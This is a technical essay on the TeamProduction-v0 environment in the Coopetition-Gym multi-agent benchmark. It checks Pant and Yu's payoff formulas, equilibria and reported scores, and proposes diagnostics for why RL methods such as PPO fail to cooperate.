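The Coopetition-Gym package contains 20 environments in which agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. TeamProduction-v0 is the simplest of the five about collective action. Of the other four, LoyaltyTeam rewards agents that keep contributing, CoalitionFormation lets a team expel members who contribute too little, PublicGoods allows punishment, and ApacheProject models the history of the Apache web server.

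Pant and Yu trained 16 learning methods, seven independent and nine with centralised training, under private, integrated and cooperative reward. Where they could, they took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, and they didn't tune them for individual environments. They ran each combination with seven random seeds, and a later extension raised this to ten for some combinations. The main runs lasted up to a million rounds. After training, the agents played 100 test episodes without exploration noise.

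The learners' scores can be compared with those of policies that don't learn. These include seven reference policies calculated from the payoff formulas, random play, tit-for-tat, and 101 fixed policies, each of which always gives the same whole percentage of the maximum, from 0% to 100%. Pant and Yu describe their dataset as 25,708 training runs, but 16 methods in 20 environments with three reward modes and seven seeds make only 6,720 runs. The fixed policies probably account for much of the difference.

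In an earlier evaluation described on the Coopetition-Gym website, a fixed policy of always giving half scored higher than every learning method. That evaluation covered ten other environments, but none of the five on collective action.

### Two descriptions of one environment

The running example follows an appendix to Pant and Yu's report, which combines geometric-mean output with a bonus whose contribution threshold is half of the total endowment. The appendix doesn't give the size of the bonus, the cost of contributing or the multiplier on output, so those values in the running example are assumptions.

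In their chapter on the mathematics, Pant and Yu give a different payoff for the collective-action group. Output depends on the sum of the contributions, and there is no bonus:

$$\pi_i = \frac{25\,(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4)^{0.7}}{4} - a_i.$$

Each agent can give up to 50. With an exponent of 0.7, output grows more slowly than total effort, although the accompanying text describes it as growing faster. The web page Coopetition-Gym's *TeamProduction-v0* lists the same formula, with only a light penalty for agents that give less than 20% of their maximum.

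The two versions pose different problems for a learner.

| | Geometric mean with a bonus | Summed effort |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gives nothing | Output is zero | The others still produce |
| Nobody gives anything | An equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Total given by selfish agents in equilibrium | Nothing, or exactly the threshold | About 137 of a possible 200 |
| Best total for the team | The maximum | The maximum |

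(The left column uses the running example's values, with a bonus large enough to sustain cooperation.)

In the summed-effort version, an agent whose teammates give nothing does best by giving its full 50, which earns it about 47, so a team can't get stuck at zero. There is also no threshold to find. Several equilibria remain because selfish agents can divide the 137 in different ways, which changes who does the work but not how much the team produces.

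The evidence leans towards summed effort. The appendix that describes the geometric mean also states that all five collective-action environments use the team-production functions in one source file. Coopetition-Gym names the same file as the source of TeamProduction-v0 and gives the summed-effort formula. The package's class documentation, *Environment Classes*, has no entry for these environments, so it doesn't show which formula they use.

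Either the source code or the scores of the fixed policies would settle the question. If there is a bonus, the score should jump as the fixed contribution passes 50%, whereas in the summed-effort version it should rise smoothly.

### A misprinted equilibrium

Pant and Yu report that selfish agents in the summed-effort game would contribute 3.53 each. Coopetition-Gym reports about 6.8 for selfish agents and about 18.4 for the contribution that is best for the team. None of these numbers follows from the formula.

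Let $S$ be the team's total contribution. One more unit from any agent raises its own share of the output by $(25 \times 0.7/4)\,S^{-0.3}$ and costs it 1. A selfish agent stops when the two are equal, so

$$S = \left(\frac{25 \times 0.7}{4}\right)^{1/0.3} = 4.375^{\,3.33} \approx 137.$$

This is the right-hand side of Pant and Yu's formula, but they present it as one agent's contribution when it is the team's total. An equal split gives 34 each, or 68% of the maximum. Each additional unit raises the team's payoff until the total reaches about 13,900. The agents can give only 200 between them, so the team does best when they give everything.

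No other choice of productivity or cost would reproduce the web page's figures, 18.4 and 6.8, which differ by a factor of 2.7. With four agents, the page's two formulas always differ by a factor of $4^{1/(1-\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is the exponent on total effort. That factor is about 102 when $\beta = 0.7$ and at least 4 for any exponent between 0 and 1.

The correction makes free-riding look much less serious. Each agent earns about 161 a round in the equal-split equilibrium and 205 if everyone gives 50, so the team's best payoff is 1.27 times what selfish agents earn. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference*, which summarises all 20 environments, gives this ratio as about 2.5.

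It also means that a bonus for reaching half of the maximum would give agents no reason to contribute more in this version, because half of 200 is 100 and selfish agents already give 137.

Integrated rewards remove what is left of the dilemma almost immediately. If each agent counts every partner's payoff at a weight of $D$, giving the full 50 is its best choice once

$$4.375\,(1+3D)\,200^{-0.3} \ge 1, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad D \ge 0.04.$$

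In the running example, the weight had to exceed one third.

### SAC and the reference policy

Independent SAC's clearest success is in the collective-action group. Pant and Yu compare it there with Oracle_Loyalty, which they describe as the highest score that any fixed contribution can reach. All scores are for integrated reward.

| Environment | Independent SAC | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
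| TeamProduction | 90,548 | 89,390 | +1.29% |
| LoyaltyTeam | 124,120 | 123,359 | +0.62% |
| PublicGoods | 183,372 | 182,166 | +0.66% |
| CoalitionFormation | 424,560 | 421,152 | +0.81% |
| ApacheProject | 5,539,736 | 5,484,826 | +1.00% |

Pant and Yu report that SAC was ahead for every seed in every environment. They conclude that it learned to vary its contribution over the episode in ways that did better than any fixed contribution.

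That explanation doesn't work for TeamProduction-v0 as either document describes it. In both versions, the payoffs in a round depend only on what the agents give in that round. The average over an episode therefore can't exceed the payoff in the best round, and a team can repeat that round by giving the same amounts every time. With the payoffs used here, the best round is when everybody gives the maximum, and doing so every round is one of the 101 fixed policies.

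If SAC really scored 1.29% more, either the reference isn't the best fixed policy or past actions affect payoffs in a way the descriptions omit. Coopetition-Gym lists trust and reputation among what the environment tracks, but gives them no role in this environment's payoffs. An effect of past actions is a more plausible explanation in LoyaltyTeam, where past contributions do affect the reward.

The reference scores are inconsistent. The five in the table average 1,260,179, which is 1% below SAC's average, but Pant and Yu's list of average scores for the whole group gives the reference average as 1,295,480, which is 1.8% above SAC's. If all five reference scores were too low by the same proportion, the correct one for TeamProduction-v0 would be about 91,900, and SAC would be 1.5% behind instead of 1.29% ahead.

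The scores don't fit the summed-effort formula either. If all four agents give 50, their payoffs total about 82,000 over a 100-round episode. Pant and Yu don't explain whether a team's score is the average or the sum of its agents' rewards. It can't be the average, because the reference scored 89,390, and the average would be at most 82,000 even if agents counted their partners' payoffs in full. If it is the sum, this team would score 82,000 with no weight on partners' payoffs and 205,000 with weights of 0.5. In that case, 89,390 could be the best fixed policy's score only if each agent gave its partners almost no weight, about 0.03 each.

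SAC probably reached about the same score as the reference policy, but that doesn't establish that the team did as well as it could. Whether it did depends on what the reference policy contributes and what reward the code gives for that contribution.

### The contribution level

Pant and Yu report that independent SAC agents settled at contributing 35% to 45% of the maximum in the collective-action environments and maintained that level throughout the episode. They count this as cooperation because the agents avoided both extremes, 0% and 100%. They don't give a separate figure for TeamProduction-v0.

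If the range applies there and the bonus starts at half of the total endowment, the team missed the bonus. This holds even if some agents contributed more than others, because an average contribution of 45% means the team contributed 45% of the total endowment. The agents could have earned the bonus in some rounds by varying their contributions between rounds, but that would not fit well with a level sustained across the episode.

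In the summed-effort version, the same range is well below the 68% that selfish agents should contribute. Agents that also count their partners' payoffs should contribute more, and a weight of 0.04 on those payoffs is enough to bring them to 100%. A contribution of 40% would then be a failure to learn, even though SAC scored higher than every other method in this group.

A simpler explanation may be that the code computes payoffs that neither description matches, with a best contribution of around 18. The Coopetition-Gym page lists the best contribution as 18.4, which is 37% of the maximum of 50 and falls inside the reported range. SAC would then have found roughly the right level, and the numbers on the web page would be correct but the formula beside them wrong.

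Pant and Yu also tested whether agents could gain by withdrawing their contributions late in an episode. All agents gave 50% until one stopped completely, and that agent did not gain at the others' expense in any of the 504 cases. Pant and Yu take this as evidence that SAC's high scores don't come from such exploitation.

The test used scripted behaviour, so its results describe the environments and can't show what SAC learned to do. It also tested the wrong kind of free-riding, in which an agent stops contributing completely. With the geometric mean, agents can gain by giving less but lose by giving nothing. With summed effort, an agent that goes from giving 25 to giving nothing also lowers its own payoff, from 132 to 128 a round. In a second set of tests, one agent halved its contribution, but Pant and Yu don't report the outcome for TeamProduction-v0.

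### PPO and the group averages

For most methods, Pant and Yu report only an average over the five collective-action environments. The table gives some of these averages, again under integrated reward.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reference for the group optimum | 1,295,480 |
| Independent SAC | 1,272,300 |
| SAC with centralised training | 1,193,689 |
| Tit-for-tat | 610,835 |
| LOLA | 460,801 |
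| PPO with centralised training | 89,460 |
| Reference for selfish equilibrium | 78,840 |
| Random play | 56,780 |
| Independent PPO | 38,490 |

Independent PPO scored about half as much as the selfish reference and a third less than random play. Tit-for-tat, which doesn't learn, did better than LOLA and both versions of PPO.

However, these averages mostly reflect ApacheProject scores, which are far larger than the others. ApacheProject accounts for 87% of independent SAC's average, and TeamProduction-v0 for 1.4%. If SAC had earned nothing in TeamProduction-v0, it would still be second in the table.

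PPO's average therefore puts only a loose limit on its score in TeamProduction-v0. An average of 38,490 means that its five scores add up to 192,450. If none of them was negative, PPO earned at most 3.5% of SAC's score in ApacheProject, so it clearly failed there. But it could still have scored 90,000 in TeamProduction-v0, which would be as good as SAC's score.

The spread of PPO's scores makes this unlikely. Their standard deviation is 56,820, larger than their mean, which suggests that one environment dominates PPO's average too. If that environment is ApacheProject and most of the spread comes from differences between environments, PPO's scores in the other four total roughly 40,000 to 50,000. Its score in TeamProduction-v0 would then be well below SAC's. This inference rests on only two summary numbers, though, and the individual score would be much better evidence.

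The comparison with random play has the same weakness, because a policy that scores very badly in the group averages could be ordinary in TeamProduction-v0. In the summed-effort version of TeamProduction-v0, agents that contribute at random should earn about 64% as much as agents that all give the maximum, and selfish agents should earn 79%. In the group averages, random play earns 4% of the optimum and the selfish reference earns 6%.

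Some averages cover different environments. Three methods with centralised training, MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG, failed numerically in every ApacheProject run with integrated reward, and Pant and Yu exclude failed runs from their averages. MADDPG's average of 152,480 should therefore cover only the other four environments. SAC averages 205,650 over those four, so MADDPG's score is 74% of SAC's, although it is only 12% of SAC's overall average.

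Pant and Yu reach opposite conclusions about centralised training. In their chapter on algorithms, they write that it does better in environments that require control of free-riding, including this group. In their results, the best independent learner beats the best centralised-training method by 11.8% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 19.4%). They also report that independent learning led in four of the five environments. The results are the better guide, but they don't show which environment was the exception.

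### How much came from the partner weights

Pant and Yu also estimate how much of each score is due to the partner weights. They subtract a method's score under private reward from its score under integrated reward, then divide the difference by the integrated-reward score. The median share was 59.7% in the collective-action group, compared with 24.2% in a group of environments about trust. They conclude that collective action depends most on agents taking their partners' payoffs into account.

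Much of this share could be arithmetic. Suppose that agents behave in exactly the same way under both rewards and all earn the same payoff, $\pi$. Under private reward, each scores $\pi$. Under integrated reward, each scores $\pi$ plus its partners' weighted payoffs, or $(1+W)\pi$, where $W$ is the sum of the weights it gives its partners. The share due to the weights is then

$$\frac{(1+W)\pi-\pi}{(1+W)\pi} = 1-\frac{1}{1+W}.$$

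The weights haven't changed anyone's behaviour here, yet they can account for most of the score.

| Weight on each partner | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 43% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 83% |

With four agents and weights of 0.5, the share is 60%, almost exactly the reported median. The arithmetic also helps explain why the collective-action group is highest, since its environments have four to six agents, while most trust environments have two.

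Pant and Yu describe a related pattern within the collective-action group, where the share rises with the number of agents $n$ roughly as $1-1/n$. The formula gives $1-1/n$ when agents behave identically and every weight is 1.

Comparing the share with this baseline would make it more informative. Suppose the share for TeamProduction-v0 were 59.7%, the group's median. If the weights were 0.3, identical behaviour would give 47%, so agents trained on private reward must have earned about 23% less than those trained on integrated reward, before counting any partner weights. The summed-effort formula predicts a similar drop, 21%, when a team goes from full contribution to the selfish equilibrium. If the weights were 0.6, the same share would mean that the privately trained agents earned about 13% more. The conclusion depends on the weights in TeamProduction-v0, which Pant and Yu don't report.

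### The missing private-reward scores

Pant and Yu trained agents on their own payoffs but don't print the scores for TeamProduction-v0, which we would need to tell whether self-interested learners cooperate. Coopetition-Gym's *Benchmark Results* page has no scores for any environment, only a notice that they are forthcoming.

Pant and Yu write that, under private reward, several methods cooperate more than the selfish equilibrium predicts, and they refer to their chapter on implicit cooperation. But the evidence in that chapter is SAC's performance against the reference and its contribution level of 35% to 45%. They attribute this cooperation to the weight that agents give their partners' payoffs, a weight that is zero under private reward.

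Pant and Yu report a few private-reward scores for other collective-action environments. In ApacheProject, MADDPG and MATD3 reached about 210,000 after 600,000 rounds and 643,000 after a million, so they were still learning quickly late in training. In CoalitionFormation, SAC with centralised training ended at exactly 114,833 in six runs, which Pant and Yu treat as a sign of unstable training. None of these methods trains agents independently. Without the score of the selfish equilibrium under the same reward, we also can't tell whether the agents cooperated.

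Fixed policies, which need no training, could provide much of the missing information. Running them in TeamProduction-v0 under private reward would show the best fixed contribution and any jump at a threshold. Running them again under integrated reward would show how much the partner weights add when behaviour stays the same. Varying one agent's contribution while holding the others fixed would locate the selfish equilibrium. The private-reward scores of SAC and PPO could then be compared with the right benchmark.

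## What does a failure to cooperate diagnose?

Pant and Yu present TeamProduction-v0 as a diagnostic test of whether a learning method can find any cooperative equilibrium in a team game. They expect a method that fails there to also fail at the more elaborate kinds of cooperation in the other four collective-action environments. They are right only if a low score reflects a weakness in the method and that weakness carries over to other games. But a method can score badly for several reasons, some unrelated to the method itself.

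### The case for simple tests

Fewer things can go wrong in a simple game, and a researcher can repeat it with little compute. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, from the documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms, advises people implementing an algorithm to look for "signs of life" on toy problems before trying harder ones.

In 2019, Ian Osband and colleagues at DeepMind built a test suite, bsuite, on this idea. Each of its small experiments targets an ability such as exploration or memory. In Deep Sea, an agent descends a square grid one row at a time, moving left or right at each step. Each move right incurs a small penalty, and the only large reward is in the bottom right corner. An agent that moves at random in a grid of 20 rows would find that reward about once in a million attempts. Because the experiment changes only the size of the grid,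 the size at which a method starts to fail measures how well it explores.

*CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark for language models, also divides its subject into parts, with four social dilemmas that test distinct components of robust cooperation.

TeamProduction-v0 is as simple as these tests, but it has one standard setting and one score, which combines the effects of incentives, exploration and everything else. A researcher could learn more from it by varying one quantity at a time. In the running example, cooperation is an equilibrium once the bonus exceeds 9.5, and policy-gradient learners with a standard deviation of 5 can sustain it once the bonus exceeds about 12.5. If a method starts to cooperate only at a bonus of 60, incentives alone don't explain all its failures at lower bonuses.

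### Checking the game first

It is worth checking before training a learner that the game has a cooperative equilibrium at the chosen parameters and that the reference score is correct.

The first check is a sweep of constant contributions, in which all four agents give 0, then 1, and so on up to 100. In the running example, each agent's payoff rises by 1 per step and, at 50, jumps by the bonus. The sweep locates the threshold but can't show whether agents would stay there. With a bonus of 5, the sweep has the same shape even though everyone giving 50 is not an equilibrium.

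The second check is therefore to compute the best deviation by holding three agents at each level and trying every contribution for the fourth. With 101 levels, this takes 10,201 rounds, about 1% of a million-round training run.

The contribution levels tested have to include the threshold. In one of their audits, Pant and Yu made one agent halve its contribution while the others stayed at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the maximum. In the running example with a bonus of 20, halving raises the agent's payoff at all four levels. At 20 and 40 there is no bonus to lose, and at 60 and 80 the team keeps the bonus. At the threshold of 50, halving lowers the agent's payoff from 70 to 59. Someone who tested only the other four levels would wrongly conclude that cooperation is never stable.

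A wrong reference value can be just as misleading. The documents for TeamProduction-v0 list two different figures for a selfish agent's contribution, 3.53 and 6.8, while the summed-effort formula implies 34. If the correct figure is 34, learners in a team that scores half as much as the selfish reference are contributing about 12 each and may just need more training. If it is 3.53, they are contributing about 1.2 each, and the first thing to check for is a bug in the code.

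A single round could show which payoff formula the environment uses. Coopetition-Gym lists team output among the values the environment returns after every step. If three agents give 50 and the fourth gives nothing, that output should be about 834 if the formula uses summed effort and zero if it uses the geometric mean.

### Checking the learner

If the game passes these checks, the next step is to test whether the learners' starting point matters by training a team that begins at the threshold. Maze's *Tricks of the Trade*, from the documentation of another learning library, suggests biasing a network's output layer when the designer already has an idea of how often the agent should choose certain actions. The same method can make an agent's first contributions average 50. If the agent uses a critic, it should train for a while before the policy starts to change, or its poor early predictions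 may push the team away from the threshold.

If a team stays at the threshold when it starts there but never reaches it from its usual starting point, it either starts outside the basin of attraction or never tries the contributions it needs. How often the team earns the bonus early in training helps distinguish these two causes. With a standard deviation of 5, a team that averages 47 earns the bonus in about one round in nine, but its contributions still fall because it is just below the tipping point. A team that averages 40 earns it in about one round in 32,000, so it has almost no experience of the bonus to learn from.

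A team that starts at the threshold and drifts away may have trouble with credit assignment. One way to check is to train a single learner with three fixed teammates who always give 50, so that the learner's own contribution decides whether the team gets the bonus. At 50, the learner's estimate of the slope from a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.6 around a true value of 1.1, so it usually has the right sign. With four learners, the agent needed about 56 rounds to bring the noise down to the size of the slope. If the lone learner stays near the threshold and the team of four doesn't, the problem is that the teammates' behavior keeps changing.

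Too much exploration noise produces the same pattern. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10, four learners drift away from the threshold but a lone learner can stay. Averaging more rounds per update should help with poor credit assignment but not with excessive noise, because then even a perfect estimate of the slope is negative.

The fixed teammates should give exactly their share. If they give 60, the learner's best choice is about 24, which still secures the bonus. It then earns 91 instead of the 80 it would get by matching them, while each teammate's payoff drops from 80 to 55. The learner's score alone would make this look like a success. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, on a contest for cooperative agents, compares the submitted agents' returns with their co-players' returns and supports using other measures alongside the submitted agents' average return.

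Repeating the training with cooperative reward tests whether private incentives contribute to the failure. When everyone contributes equally, one more unit from any agent raises the group's average payoff by 0.25, so contributions should climb from almost any positive level to 100. If they don't, free-riding can't be the explanation, because agents no longer gain from it. If they do, training with private reward could have failed because there was no cooperative equilibrium or because the team started outside that equilibrium's basin of attraction. Starting the team at the threshold distinguishes between these two explanations.

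Detecting unstable training requires scores from throughout training and from several runs. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation warns that performance can drop sharply during training and that results can vary with the random seed alone. A fall from 80 to 52 is expected given the incentives, but a team that holds at 52 for a long time and then collapses in some runs probably has an unstable learner. Smaller updates should prevent such a collapse but would only delay a fall caused by the payoffs. An AIhub article on a multi-agent version of PPO reports that tighter limits on each policy change generally made training more stable.

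The table gives the expected pattern for each cause in the running example, with moderate exploration noise.

| Cause | Best deviation when all give 50 | Team starts at 50 | One learner starts at 50, teammates fixed | Cooperative reward, usual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperative equilibrium | Gains | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Start outside the basin | Loses | Holds | Holds | Rises |
| Contributions never tried | Loses | Holds | Holds | Rises, unless it starts near zero |
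| Poor credit assignment | Loses | Drifts away | Holds | Usually rises |
| Unstable training | Loses | Holds, then may collapse | May collapse | May collapse |

The table has no row for a wrong reference value because that error doesn't affect the agents' behavior. They may be playing an equilibrium while the researcher compares their results with the wrong number. Real failures can also have more than one cause, so removing one may only reveal another.

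### The case of independent PPO

Independent PPO averaged about half the score of the selfish reference across the collective-action environments. Extreme free-riding doesn't explain this shortfall, because a team of successful free-riders wouldn't score below a selfish equilibrium.

In the summed-effort version of TeamProduction-v0, every equilibrium gives the team the same total payoff. A team that earns less is not in equilibrium, so at least one agent could gain by changing its contribution. If all four agents give 5, for example, each earns about 46 a round, and one that switched to 50 would earn about 66. Its low contribution is a mistake even by selfish standards. (PPO's separate score in TeamProduction-v0 isn't known, so this may not be where it failed.)

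One possible cause is the scale of the actions. According to Stable-Baselines3, most algorithms draw continuous actions from a normal distribution that starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It recommends rescaling actions to run from -1 to 1, because forgetting to do so can harm learning and is hard to debug. The slides *Which algorithm is better?* give the example of limits of -1000 and 1000, where the sampled actions all stay near zero.

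In TeamProduction-v0, contributions run from 0 to 50. Without rescaling, half of an untrained PPO agent's draws would be negative and so count as 0, and about 98% would be below 2. The average contribution would be 0.4, less than 1% of the maximum.

What happens next depends on the payoff formula. If it sums effort, one more unit returns almost four times its cost when total effort is this low, so selfish agents should increase their effort. PPO limits each update to a move of roughly 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1, so reaching 34 would take about 170 updates. A million rounds in batches of 2,000 allow 500 updates, so the agents could reach it, but slowly.

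With the geometric mean, the team would probably be stuck. An agent that contributes one unit while its teammates draw from the same distribution gets back about 0.17 on average. Even under cooperative reward, its share of the cost is 0.25, so contributing the unit still lowers the reward.

Some circumstantial evidence favours this explanation. Pant and Yu trained both independent PPO and independent SAC through Stable-Baselines3. SAC, which rescales its output to fit the limits, came first among the learning methods in this group. PPO also scored below random play in the benchmark's groups on interdependence and reciprocity, so its poor performance isn't specific to free-riding. In a separate experiment, Pant and Yu gave agents a second action between 0 and 1, and at one setting PPO drove it to 0 in most runs. Raising the reward for randomness from 0.005 to 0.20 didn't prevent this. A standard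 deviation of 1 is wide enough to explore a range of 1, but half of the first draws would still fall below the lower limit.

Pant and Yu trained independent A2C, an older relative of PPO, through the same library, which by default gives A2C the same kind of starting distribution. A2C scored more than four times as much as random play in the collective-action group. This is evidence against the idea that unscaled actions were enough to cause PPO's failure, since they should then have hurt A2C too.

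Coopetition-Gym lists the raw range, from 0 to the agent's endowment, as the action space. The training code may or may not rescale it, so the hypothesis is untested. The easiest check is to compare PPO's score in each environment with the scores of the constant policies that give 0% and 1%. If they match, training hardly changed PPO's policy. The contributions in the first batch of training would be more direct evidence, because they would average near 0 without rescaling and near 25 with it.

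Rerunning PPO with rescaled actions would also be informative, but rescaling both widens the range that the agent explores and moves its starting point from the bottom of the range to the middle. A fair comparison would include a rescaled agent that starts near zero.

### Successes that need no learning

The starting point matters because the team just reaches the bonus threshold when every agent contributes the middle of its range. In the running example, a new SAC agent's contributions are spread symmetrically around 50, so four untrained agents reach the threshold of 200 in half of all rounds. If a researcher tests them without exploration noise, each contributes very nearly 50, and small random differences in their initial networks determine whether the team collects the bonus every time or never.

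A team that collects the bonus after training may therefore have learned to cooperate, or it may have stayed where it began. The untrained team's score is the obvious baseline, but lowering the threshold is a stronger test. If it drops to 120, or 30 each, policy-gradient learners with a standard deviation of 5 should move from 50 each to about 32 and stay there, while a team that isn't learning stays at 50. Raising the threshold is less informative. At 280, or 70 each, a team that starts at 50 is below the tipping point, so even a good learner's contributions would fall.

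The team that has learned nothing would also earn more, 70 per agent each round compared with 52. Scores would therefore rank the two teams in the wrong order, so the researcher has to look at the agents' contributions.

The same caution applies to random play and to constant policies at 50%. They can do well in games that reward moderate contributions, and a learning method that starts in the middle begins with that advantage. A PPO agent with rescaled actions would also start there, but with a standard deviation of 50 units before clipping. At that spread, the bonus adds only about a tenth of a unit to the value of contributing one more unit, and it would need to add about half a unit. The team could easily drift away from the middle before its noise shrank, turning an apparent early success into a failure.

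### The learner or the incentives

An agent trained on its own payoff is supposed to defect in a true dilemma, so a low cooperation score there can be a sign of skill. CoopEval reports that recent language models consistently defect in dilemmas played once, whether or not they reason before answering. It also cites earlier work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less.

To tell whether the learners or the incentives failed, it helps to ask whether an agent could have earned more by acting differently while its teammates acted as before. If the bonus is zero and the team's contributions fall to nothing, no agent could have. The learners responded correctly to their rewards, so the incentives failed. The learners failed if a team gives 5 each in the summed-effort game, because every agent could have earned more.

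The threshold game has an intermediate case. With a bonus of 20 and all four agents at zero, no agent could have gained by changing alone, but all four would be better off at 50. Each learner has found its best response, so it seems wrong to blame any one of them. The failure was in how they jointly settled on an equilibrium, and a different start or a common schedule might have changed the result.

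Defection can reasonably be called a failure whatever the rewards were, because people want AI systems to cooperate even when the system loses by it. But that failure comes from choosing a private reward, and a better algorithm for maximising that reward would not remove it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* accepts that prompts and fine-tuning can make models more cooperative where providers and users choose to apply them. It argues that an open system can't count on every participant receiving the same moral instruction, or on the instruction surviving stronger optimisation. It therefore looks at how to redesign the interaction so that rational agents can cooperate. CoopEval compares mechanisms of this kind, and a threshold bonus is also one if it is large enough.

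### Does failure carry over to harder games?

Pant and Yu's prediction about harder games is testable, but they don't report a test of it. Independent SAC is the only learning method whose score they print separately for all five collective-action environments, and it did well in every one. To test the prediction, one would count how many of the methods that failed in TeamProduction-v0 also failed elsewhere. Their released dataset includes a table of scores by method and environment that could be a starting point.

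There is reason to expect exceptions, because the harder environments contain aids to cooperation that the simple one lacks. LoyaltyTeam works like Yu and Pant's loyalty model, except that it counts the teammates' average payoff instead of each payoff separately and bases an agent's loyalty score on its recent contributions. With the summed-effort formula, an agent with a loyalty score of at least about 0.11 does best by contributing the maximum when its teammates do too. Selfish agents in TeamProduction-v0 should already contribute 68% of the maximum, which would give them a loyalty score of 0.68 in LoyaltyTeam. So a learner that correctly holds back in the simple game may also correctly contribute the maximum in LoyaltyTeam. Punishment in PublicGoods and expulsion in CoalitionFormation could have similar effects.

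A strong correlation between scores in the different environments wouldn't show a common difficulty in finding cooperation either. If unscaled actions held PPO back, they would lower its scores in every environment with a wide range of actions, whether or not it had trouble finding cooperation. The 16 methods also aren't independent, since several are variants of PPO and three others belong to a single family. A convincing test would require fixing the faults unrelated to cooperation and measuring each method against the correct equilibrium of each game before checking whether failure in the simple game predicts failure in the others.
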